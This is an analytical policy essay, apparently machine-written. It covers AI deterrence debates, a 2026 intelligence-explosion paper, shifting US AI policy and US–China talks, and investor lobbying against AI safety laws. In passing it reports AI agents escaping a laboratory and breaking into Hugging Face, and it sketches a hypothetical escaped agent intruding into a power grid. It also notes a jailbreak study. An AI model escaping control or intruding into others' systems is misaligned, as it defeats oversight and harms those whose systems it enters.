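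They suggest ways to make the standoff safer. States would tell each other in advance what they would attack and why, build data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them. Inspections would separate dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services. The standoff would eventually give way to a slow, internationally supervised effort to build superintelligence, with the benefits shared. They deny advocating attacks and say they are describing a situation that already exists. That is only partly true, since they also advise states to expand their arsenal of cyberattacks against AI projects.

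The main objection, made in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), is that states could not tell when a rival had crossed the line that would justify sabotage. AI takes over research gradually, so no single step would clearly justify an attack, and a foreign government would have to judge a rival's progress through espionage. Threats could in theory force the rival to accept inspections, but a state needs to know what is happening before it can make a credible threat. MIRI also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project, because developers could restart from a saved copy. It would draw the line much earlier, at chipmaking or large concentrations of computing power. Wildeford likewise argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI deterrence lacks a trigger as clear as a nuclear attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more favourable to deterrence as a way to slow a race,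 but warns of military escalation and doubts that deterrence could halt AI progress for good.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that fully automated research is a usable threshold and that deterrence does not need a precise one. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, but they have never specified how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested them. Hendrycks and Khoja expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give others time to react. They think that delay would still be worthwhile and that the danger of escalation comes from the race itself.

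The reply is stronger on precision than on detection. A country can see that its power grid has failed, but automated research may look like any other work in a data centre. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on inspections to detect it, and argue that the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to accept them. If they are right, deterrence is a route to the kind of verified agreement that MIRI wants. If states refuse inspections, deterrence would leave two nuclear powers attacking each other's infrastructure on uncertain intelligence.

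Hendrycks and MIRI both expect an uncontrolled race to end in disaster, and both would accept force as a last resort, but MIRI wants a treaty first. Hendrycks and his co-authors dismiss a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid, and they think states will break any treaty not backed by the threat of force. People who are alarmed about AI can therefore support either a treaty or rivalry between states, depending on what they believe about governments.

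Hendrycks's shift fits the timing of political events. In September 2024 California's governor vetoed a safety bill co-sponsored by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the centre's lobbying arm. In November a US congressional commission recommended a Manhattan Project for AI, which *Superintelligence Strategy* criticises at length. The audience mattered too. The Action Fund urged policymakers to adopt the strategy partly "to ensure U.S. leadership", an argument that suited Washington in 2025. New evidence of danger does not explain the shift, because Hendrycks had already published a list of unsolved safety problems in 2021 and his stated reasons in 2025 concerned the behaviour of states.

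Hendrycks advised both xAI and Scale AI for a salary of one dollar, so he had little to gain directly. His co-authors had more to gain. The strategy calls for wider military use of AI and secure drone supplies; Scale AI sold services to the US military, and Schmidt had backed a military drone company. The strategy also calls for tighter control of chips and dangerous open models, which many technology companies oppose.

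### The intelligence explosion paper of September 2026

Hinton and Bengio returned to the subject of automated research in a paper with 20 co-authors on 28 September 2026, according to Olson's *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (2026). The co-authors included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Pachocki and Clark signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), so the paper does not commit their companies.

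In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI that improves AI could compress years of progress into months or less. The answer depends largely on r, which is roughly the number of times software quality doubles when research effort doubles. Once AI does all the research, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Estimates of r for three areas of AI research centre on values between 1.2 and 1.9. Using the averages behind these estimates, they calculate that each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the last. If the first took 4.5 months, nine doublings would take about 17 months, and progress would then be more than ten times as fast as today.

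The data are limited, and in two of the three areas the plausible range for r extends below 1. The calculation also leaves out shortages of computing power and data. The authors accept that either shortage could slow progress, and that the explosion might never happen.

They ask governments for three things:

- To see what is happening inside companies, governments should consider compulsory reports on how much AI research is automated and how fast it is advancing. Independent auditors could evaluate systems before internal use or work inside the companies.
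- To be able to slow an explosion, they should consider safety conditions for further development, limits on how far capabilities may rise in a given period, and ways to pause particular work in data centres. They should also prepare methods of verifying agreements, at home or between states.
- To cope with the effects, they should draw up emergency plans, strengthen defences against biological attacks and protect the checks on government power.

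These requests are milder than the prohibition that Hinton and Bengio had endorsed eleven months earlier. The 22 authors mostly ask governments to "consider" measures, and they warn that a government could abuse its powers by slowing every company except a favourite. Because the paper contains only what all of them could accept, it does not show that Hinton and Bengio had softened their own positions. The limit on growth in capability resembles one that OpenAI's leaders had proposed in 2023.

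In a passage on preventing conflict, the paper recommends negotiating international agreements. It also says states should clarify "whether and how they would deter another actor" from scaling up automated research, citing *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hinton and Bengio thus put their names to a paper that treats treaties and deterrence as options a government might use together.

The paper's figures support both sides of the argument over sabotage. Seventeen months would give a rival time to respond, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect. But the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. A foreign government would have found it hard to decide which percentage justified a threat, and it could see the figures only because Anthropic chose to publish them.

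## The United States: building international institutions, rejecting them, and talking to China

Any treaty, inspectorate or system of deterrence for frontier AI would have to include the United States, because most of the leading developers are American. The first Trump administration, the Biden administration and the second Trump administration all wanted the country to lead in AI but disagreed about whether international bodies would help.

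### Trump's first term

In May 2019 the United States and 41 other countries adopted the AI principles of the OECD, a Paris organisation whose members are mostly rich democracies. Under the principles, AI systems should be robust, secure and safe, and the people who build and run them should be accountable. The principles are not binding, and the OECD has no inspectors. Michael Kratsios, then a White House technology adviser, went to Paris to support the principles. A month later Trump and the other G20 leaders endorsed principles based on the OECD's.

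In 2020 the United States also joined the Global Partnership on AI, a group for joint research on responsible uses of the technology. It was the last G7 country to join because its officials had feared the partnership would lead to heavy regulation. Kratsios presented the decision to join as a way for democracies to counter China.

In 2026 Kratsios told the New Delhi summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. That position is closer to his 2019 one than it looks, because the principles he supported then left every decision to national governments. Trump had already signed an order that year called "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", and in the same month as the OECD agreement, the Commerce Department put the Chinese company Huawei on its trade blacklist. But Trump's first-term officials thought that international agreements on AI could serve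 American interests, so the later hostility to such agreements was not a long-standing Republican doctrine.

### What the Biden administration built

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president demand information from industry. Any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the government about the training, its measures to protect the finished model from theft, and the results of its safety tests. The threshold was 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. Companies also had to report any computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second.

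A cluster of that size, running at its theoretical maximum speed, would take 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the threshold for models. Real training runs usually achieve less than half the maximum speed, so a month is more realistic. The government would therefore have known about the hardware before anyone used it for a reportable model.

The order required companies to report on their models but not to get a licence. A company could train a model above the threshold, report alarming test results and still release it. MIRI's draft treaty would make it illegal to exceed its upper limit, which is a hundred times lower than the order's threshold.

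The Commerce Department also set up an AI Safety Institute inside NIST, the federal agency for measurement and standards. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their major models before and after release. That November, in San Francisco, the institute hosted the first meeting of an international network of similar institutes. The network had nine other members, including Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, but not China.

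American diplomats drafted the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which the Assembly adopted without a vote in March 2024. More than 120 countries, including China, co-sponsored it. The resolution encouraged governments to adopt safeguards for civilian AI but created no new body or legal duty.

Biden's officials combined this diplomacy with an effort to hold China back. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, his national security adviser, said that in technologies such as advanced chips the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the best AI chips and the machines that make them. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, then produced versions that fell just under the limits, and in October 2023 the department tightened the rules to cover them. In its last week the administration issued a rule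 that sorted countries into three groups. Close allies could buy chips freely, most countries faced limits on quantity, and China and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost nothing. The rule also restricted exports of the most powerful models, unless their developers had published the weights.

Biden's government also talked to China about the risks of AI. Officials from both countries met in Geneva in May 2024, and in November Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

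### The reversal of 2025

The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's order, and Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed an order telling officials to find and undo anything agencies had done under Biden's order that hindered American leadership in AI. He also gave them 180 days to write an action plan.

Vice-President JD Vance explained the new approach to foreign leaders at the Paris summit on 11 February. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and criticised European rules on privacy and online content. He also said that when a large company asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public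 or the company. The United States then declined to sign the summit's statement.

Vance said that some concerns about safety were still valid, and he asked for international regulation that encouraged AI development instead of strangling it. He also warned other countries against buying technology from authoritarian governments. The speech was mainly an attempt to win customers, and his complaint about foreign rules was that they put American companies at a disadvantage.

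In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced it would rescind Biden's three-group export rule, two days before companies had to comply. In June it renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. CAISI's new tasks included opposing burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, but it would still test models for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons.

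The Action Plan of July 2025 kept more of the old safety agenda than its language about dominance suggests. It called for CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and for research into how models work internally and how to control them. It also proposed that federally funded laboratories buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers. But it called for NIST to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. One of the orders Trump signed with the plan set up a programme to export complete packages of American chips, models and applications.

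On 23 September 2025 Trump proposed at the UN an AI system to verify compliance with the ban on biological weapons, and said his government would lead an international effort on it. The next day, however, his adviser Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". In February 2026 the United States voted against the membership of a new UN scientific panel on AI.

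| Measure from before 2025 | What the second Trump administration did |
|---|---|
| Compulsory reports on large training runs | Abolished, January 2025 |
| Three-group rule on exports of chips and models | Abandoned, May 2025 |
| AI Safety Institute | Renamed CAISI, June 2025 |
| Testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Kept |
| International network of institutes | Kept; its members dropped "safety" from the name in December 2025 |
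| Chip controls on China | Kept, but with more sales allowed |
| OECD principles | Kept |

The most important loss was the duty to report. CAISI could still test a model if the developer agreed, but no federal rule now required a company to tell the government that it was training one. CAISI also took on a competitive purpose. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models, which found that the most secure one complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The finding matters to anyone who uses the model, and it also helped an administration that wanted other countries to buy American technology.

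Chip policy fits the national-lead position less well. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had yet shipped. A government that mainly wanted to stay ahead would have reason to refuse these sales, unless it thought Chinese developers would otherwise turn to Chinese chips. On 16 November the department moved to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in data centres abroad, amid a scandal over Nvidia's links to a company accused of helping to supply such chips to China.

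### Control by export law and by promise in 2026

In June 2026 the administration applied export controls to American AI models. Anthropic said the restrictions halted access to two of its models on 12 June. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and access resumed the next day (The News International, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*). The previous year, the same administration had abandoned a rule that treated powerful models as exports.

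Export law lets Washington intervene quickly, without a new act of Congress or a general power to judge whether a model is safe. But it is a clumsy way to make AI safer, because it is meant to keep technology from foreign adversaries and has little to do with whether a company can control its own model. A few weeks later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a failure of control that an export ban could not have prevented.

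Trump's next measures relied on companies' promises. On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for the subject, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. An outside auditor could still make a difference if the companies let it see everything and publish what it found.

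On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or "SI", instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allowed, as Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* reports. The order's stated reason is that the old term no longer fits today's leading systems, and Trump also asked officials to propose a federal definition of the new one. In American documents since then, "super intelligence" has meant advanced AI, not the far more capable systems that MIRI wants to prohibit. A dialogue or task force with the term in its name therefore does not imply that the government expects such systems soon.

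Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, leads it with the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and will consult companies, consumers, operators of critical infrastructure and religious organisations, among others, according to the Associated Press article *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

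The Super Intelligence Force must first report on the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should do about them. The report is due within 120 days, or around the start of February 2027 if counted from the announcement. Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI* says the group will also examine how agencies learn of hacks, breaches and other failures involving AI, and how they could respond better with their existing powers. Washington may therefore regain some of the information it gave up when Trump revoked Biden's order, though so far this would only be a recommendation.

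Explaining his task, Clayton said, "The risk of not being first is high," according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). He argued that being first in the race would put the country in a better position to deal with the dangers. That argument is coherent for threats from a foreign rival but weaker for the dangers described in the intelligence explosion paper, which arise inside whichever company is furthest ahead.

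### The dialogue with Beijing

American and Chinese teams discussed AI as part of their economic consultations shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, and called the exchange candid and constructive, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The two presidents met there in late September but reached no formal AI agreement, as *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out. American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the leaders met.

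Each government then described two results, a channel through which either side could warn the other about an AI incident and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. The Chinese foreign ministry called the dialogue the China-US AI Dialogue, while the White House called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* finds the two accounts otherwise similar.

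Suppose the channel had to handle an AI agent that escapes from an American laboratory during a test and gets into a Chinese power company's control system. Beijing sees an intrusion from American servers. Someone in Washington must first learn what happened, which depends on the laboratory noticing and telling the government. That person must then know whom to call to explain that it was an accident, and the official in Beijing must have some reason to believe it. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, worries about this last step because neither side has an obvious way to prove that an attack was not deliberate.

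The published descriptions also leave the earlier steps undecided. Stephen Wu, an investor who commented on the plan, asked what would count as an incident and who would sit at each end. A stolen model, an intrusion and a market crash would need different experts. Washington can only pass on warnings it receives, so the Force's review of how agencies learn about failures could help.

In early November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the work had begun. He expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). If they did so in detail, each would learn what the other considers a dangerous model, which would help with any later agreement.

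The presidents themselves spoke on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The main result was an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act on its own in major military operations. Bessent announced it in an American television interview the next day. The Straits Times' report on the interview, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, does not mention testing models or progress on the incident channel.

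VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains the understanding. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. That is consistent with what Bessent said but much vaguer, and it does not mention weapons.

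The Shenzhen understanding covers far more than the Lima statement of 2024, which concerned only nuclear weapons, but it is much less precise. It is fairly clear, at least in principle, whether a human or a machine ordered a nuclear launch. But in an air battle, an officer might approve 200 targets in ten minutes from a software-generated list, and a government could say that a human had been involved in every decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's advice. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) reports that the American defence secretary has announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

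Bessent saw no conflict between the understanding and the race. He said the United States "must stay ahead" and that strong American laboratories were the best defence against attacks using Chinese models. He considered the human-control promise unrelated to competition. He is right that it does not slow anyone down, which is probably why both sides could accept it so easily.

### The bill to stop a model

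In September 2026 senators were negotiating a law that would impose a "duty of care" on the largest AI developers. The commerce secretary could ask a company to prove it was taking reasonable steps to prevent catastrophic harm, according to a Senate aide and a lobbyist cited in Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state laws. Its drafters include the Republican leader John Thune, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

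That text was a draft under negotiation. Members of the House have formally introduced two bills that would grant similar powers. The FRONTIER Act, by the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, would let the government stop companies from deploying dangerous models. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the power to the Department of Homeland Security instead of Commerce.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the second bill would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, if a company that offers them to others earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Such companies would have to keep the ability to shut their systems down, and would have to report incidents within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. Anyone who defied an emergency order could be fined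 up to $20 million a day.

Lieu and a Republican colleague introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, but the bill might not have covered that event. It excludes incidents in structured testing and applies only to systems that companies offer to others. The break-in began in a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The Democrats will take over in January 2027 with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 and 67 votes if everyone is present. A law that lets the government stop a model will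 therefore need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes.

### Why the policy changed in 2025

The change of personnel explains the 2025 reversal very well. The central act was the repeal of Biden's order. The Republicans had promised it six months before taking office, and Trump carried it out within hours of his inauguration. People with other views replaced the officials who had believed in the safety institutes, and there is no sign that those officials changed their minds.

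Kratsios is a partial exception because he served in both Trump administrations, but the institutions he was responding to had changed. In 2019 international AI governance consisted of a page or two of principles among friendly governments. By September 2025 the UN had agreed to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue in which every member state, including China, would take part. Someone who always wanted loose cooperation among democracies could support the 2019 principles and oppose the UN plans without changing his mind. That doesn't fully explain his tone, or Washington's refusal to sign a statement in Paris that would have been no more binding than the OECD principles. The new administration's politics are the likelier cause of both.

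The change in personnel had less effect on policy towards China. Sullivan and Vance would have agreed that the United States should stay ahead of China in advanced chips and models. Biden's officials thought allies and international standards would help preserve that lead, but Trump's thought they would mostly burden American companies.

### Why it changed again in 2026

The changes of 2026 are harder to explain, since the same president was in charge. One possible cause is AI's growing ability to break into computers. This fits the events of June, when the government restricted Anthropic's models a month before the Hugging Face break-in. The administration acted before any public disaster, even though this hurt a leading American company. But the restrictions lasted less than three weeks. If officials had concluded that such models were too dangerous to release without permission, they would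 probably have asked Congress for a permanent power to withhold that permission. Trump instead chose an accord that depends on the companies' good will.

After agents escaped from a laboratory that summer, a channel for warnings was an obvious thing to want, and the Force's instructions on breaches and hacks seem to be a response to the same events. Governments often react to an accident by improving how they hear about the next one, which they can do without deciding whether the activity itself should slow down.

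The talks took the form they did because they were part of the United States' bargaining with China. AI came up in trade consultations, the treasury secretary spoke for the dialogue on the American side, and the announcements came when the presidents met and needed something to show. AI safety may have been a convenient subject to agree on. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution also suggests that Trump's confidence in the American lead in AI gave him room to approve the talks. If so, a strong Chinese model could make him less willing to continue them.

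The midterm elections may have affected what Trump said about working with China on AI. On 29 September, four days after the two governments announced their dialogue, he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI. In November, less than three weeks after his party's defeat, he told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together. He added that he would not accept rules that destroyed trillions of dollars of value. The elections cannot have caused the dialogue, which came first, although the public's worries about AI were already well known before polling day.

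Trump also varied his message with his audience. During the same trip to Shenzhen, he told the summit that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" that would control or stifle the technology. His statements are consistent if he distinguishes a deal between the two strongest AI powers from rules made by a wider group of countries. Such a deal keeps the decisions in Washington and Beijing, whereas wider rulemaking would give a vote to countries with no frontier AI companies.

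### A new stance or crisis management

The American position on international bodies was the same in 2026 as in 2025. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House official said on 1 September that Washington would press the other G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. The United States holds the group's presidency this year and has reduced its sixteen working groups to four tracks. NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* describes AI as one of the main subjects of the leaders' summit, mostly as a field for innovation. The leaders do not meet until 14 and 15 December, at Trump's resort in Doral near Miami, so there is no joint text on AI yet.

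US policy on China did change, since the 2025 Action Plan had mentioned Chinese influence in international bodies only as something to counter. But much of the change restored what had existed in 2024, when Biden's officials held AI talks in Geneva and obtained the nuclear statement in Lima, although the incident channel is new. On domestic rules, Washington moved from leaving companies alone to asking them for promises, and briefly used compulsion in June.

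On 26 September, the day after the White House described the new dialogue, Trump himself said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI*, 2026). Nothing he has agreed to since contradicts this. The accord, the Force and the dialogue would each leave an American company free to train the largest model it can afford. US policy in 2026 so far is therefore best described as crisis management by a government that still holds the national-lead position.

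Crisis management can lead to broader agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months later. Supporters of an AI agreement can fairly hope for something similar, since officials who talk regularly about accidents may find other things to settle. The comparison is imperfect because each side could detect the other's atmospheric tests with its own instruments, and the treaty left out underground tests, which were much harder to detect. Large AI training runs are more like the underground tests. Chan thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

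Some decisions would suggest that the administration had really changed its position. Washington and Beijing could publish a definition of an incident that requires each to report its own companies' failures. The Super Intelligence Force could recommend restoring the legal requirement that developers report large training runs, and Trump could sign a bill that lets an agency block an American model within the United States. Any of these would burden American companies for the sake of safety, which the administration has so far done for only 19 days.

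## Silicon Valley investors and the campaign against AI safety regulation

Much of the American pressure against safety rules for AI developers has come from venture capitalists, who buy stakes in young companies and profit if a few grow large. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the best organised of these investors, founded Andreessen Horowitz, a Californian firm usually called a16z, in 2009. It has invested heavily in cryptocurrency, defence and AI. Its founders want government to punish harmful uses of AI but not regulate its development, and they want the United States to stay ahead of China.

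### Andreessen's essays of 2023

Andreessen published "Why AI Will Save the World" on 6 June 2023, three weeks after Sam Altman asked Congress for licensing and a week after the statement on extinction risk. He said he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington, Shin (2023) reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*.

Andreessen (2023) described AI as something people own and control "like any other technology", and dismissed the idea that it might decide to kill anyone. He compared the campaign for regulation to Prohibition, which Baptists supported because they thought drinking was wrong and bootleggers supported because it made them rich. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), he cast sincere believers in an AI disaster as the Baptists and people who exploit the panic as the bootleggers. His bootleggers included chief executives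 who would gain from rules that kept competitors out. Questioning the motives of people who support regulation does not settle whether AI is dangerous.

Marc Andreessen thought large AI companies should be free to build as fast as they could, but not to form a "government-protect cartel" (quoted in The Decoder, *Will AI save the world?*). He thought open-source developers should face no barriers. In his view, the greatest risk was "that China wins global AI dominance" and the West does not (*Why AI Will Save the World*, excerpted on buchman.co.il).

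In "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published in October 2023, Marc Andreessen wrote that any slowing of AI would cost lives, and that allowing deaths AI could have prevented was "a form of murder".

### Little Tech and the endorsement of Trump

In *The Little Tech Agenda* (5 July 2024), Andreessen and Horowitz called bad government policy the greatest threat to "Little Tech", their name for startups. They argued that large companies lobby for complicated rules because they can afford to comply and startups can't. They promised to support politicians who helped startups, regardless of party or views on other issues.

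Besides their complaints about AI, Andreessen and Horowitz objected to investigations of cryptocurrency companies, pressure on banks to drop startups as customers, and obstacles to large companies buying small ones. They said Biden's proposed tax on unrealised capital gains, which are increases in the value of assets the owner has not sold, would "absolutely kill" startups and the venture industry. A founder with shares worth $200 million on paper could owe millions in cash without being able to sell any of them. But the two men exaggerated the danger to founders, because the proposal applied only to people worth more than $100 million and let those with mostly unsellable assets postpone the tax on those assets for a charge.

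Eleven days after publishing the agenda, Horowitz and Andreessen endorsed Trump in a podcast episode, *Trump Vs. Biden* (2024), which compared the candidates on cryptocurrency, AI and tax. They said they had met Trump, as well as Biden's chief of staff, national security adviser and commerce secretary, but had failed to get a meeting with Biden. Gary Gensler, who was leading the Securities and Exchange Commission's campaign against crypto companies, had turned down at least half a dozen requests to meet. Masnick (2026) quotes these passages in *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* and concludes that the two men cared more about access than policy.

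After the election, Andreessen gave a more dramatic account of the Washington meetings. In remarks quoted in PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026), he said officials had told him AI would be "a game of two or three big companies" working closely with the government. He said they had also told him not to fund AI startups, because the government would not allow them.

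Biden's published policies do not match this account. His executive order made companies report on very large training runs, which few startups could afford. Two weeks after the endorsement of Trump, Biden's Commerce Department advised against restricting open-weight models for the time being, and many startups build on such models. Officials may have been blunter in private, or Andreessen may have mistaken a prediction about the cost of frontier AI for a threat. AEI's *A Venture Capitalist as AI and Crypto Czar* echoed his concern about the growth of executive power but said he might have been "a bit hyperbolic" about censorship.

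### California's SB 1047

While the two men were complaining about Washington, the most important fight over AI safety rules was taking place in California. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In its final form it covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Developers of such models would have had to:

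- write a safety plan before training, protect the model against theft and be able to shut it down completely;
- assess before release whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure costing at least $500 million, and withhold it if the risk was unreasonable;
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026;
- report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, and not punish employees who raised concerns.

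The operations threshold was the same as in Biden's order, but the duties went far beyond reporting.

Opponents of SB 1047, California's AI safety bill, included the startup investors a16z and Y Combinator, Meta, Google, OpenAI and several Democrats in Congress, among them Nancy Pelosi. The AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, whose company a16z had funded, also opposed it. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and the actors' union supported it.

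No ordinary startup trained models on that scale. Even Meta's largest open model that summer had taken about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, less than half the threshold. The investors' better argument was that the bill could later harm companies it did not regulate. If Meta published a model above the threshold and someone modified it to attack a power grid, Meta might be liable. It could respond by keeping future models private, and startups that relied on free models would lose them.

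Some of the other claims were less fair. In an open letter to a16z and Y Combinator, Wiener complained that opponents were telling people that developers could go to prison for failing to predict misuse. The original bill did include a perjury penalty, but it was for lying to the state about safety.

In August Wiener accepted amendments that replaced the perjury penalty with civil fines and dropped a planned regulatory agency. The attorney general could no longer seek penalties for poor safety practices before harm occurred, unless the threat was imminent. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" instead of providing "reasonable assurance" of safety. A company that modified someone else's model would become responsible for it only after spending more than $10 million on the changes. This last amendment directly protected startups but left Meta with a reason to stop publishing models,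 and a16z still opposed the bill.

The legislature passed SB 1047 by large majorities at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, even though a small specialised model could be just as dangerous, and that it might give the public false confidence. Taken literally, this was an argument for covering more developers, which the investors would have disliked even more. A year later Newsom signed another bill by Senator Scott Wiener, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents but does not require audits.

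### Sacks and the attempt to override state laws

Trump's victory brought some of the investors and their colleagues into government. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and co-host of the *All-In* podcast, had held a fundraiser for Trump at his San Francisco home in June 2024. That December, Trump chose him as his adviser, or "czar", on AI and cryptocurrency. Sriram Krishnan, a partner at a16z, became a White House AI adviser. Scott Kupor, the firm's former managing partner, took over the government's personnel office and is now a vice-chair of the Super Intelligence Force.

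Before Trump took office, Broadband Breakfast advised readers to study the Little Tech agenda to learn how he would govern. By February 2026, officials were calling a16z first when they considered any measure affecting AI, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Spider's Web's *Nie rządzi żadną firmą, słucha się go Trump* (2026). A former official said the firm's chief lobbyist could in practice veto proposals. The White House denies this.

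The investors and several large technology companies wanted federal law to preempt state AI laws like Wiener's. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied the ban to federal money for broadband, because a budget bill passed by simple majority cannot include provisions with no real effect on spending. Republican governors objected. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, which protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, agreed to a five-year version and then abandoned it.

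On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban. The margin overstates the opposition, since even Cruz voted for removal once the compromise had collapsed. Supporters tried to pass the ban through the annual defence bill that autumn and failed again.

Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025. The Daily Upside's *Silicon Valley's Most Prestigious VC Pitches AI Regulatory Ideas to Congress* reports that in it he threatened to withhold federal funds and told the attorney general to sue states whose laws endangered American dominance in AI. An executive order can't override a state law, because that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, another law on frontier models, the same month.

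### Leading the Future and its rivals

In August 2025, the investors also started Leading the Future, a super PAC that wants light national regulation that overrides state laws. A super PAC can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency group that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 rewarding friendly candidates and punishing others.

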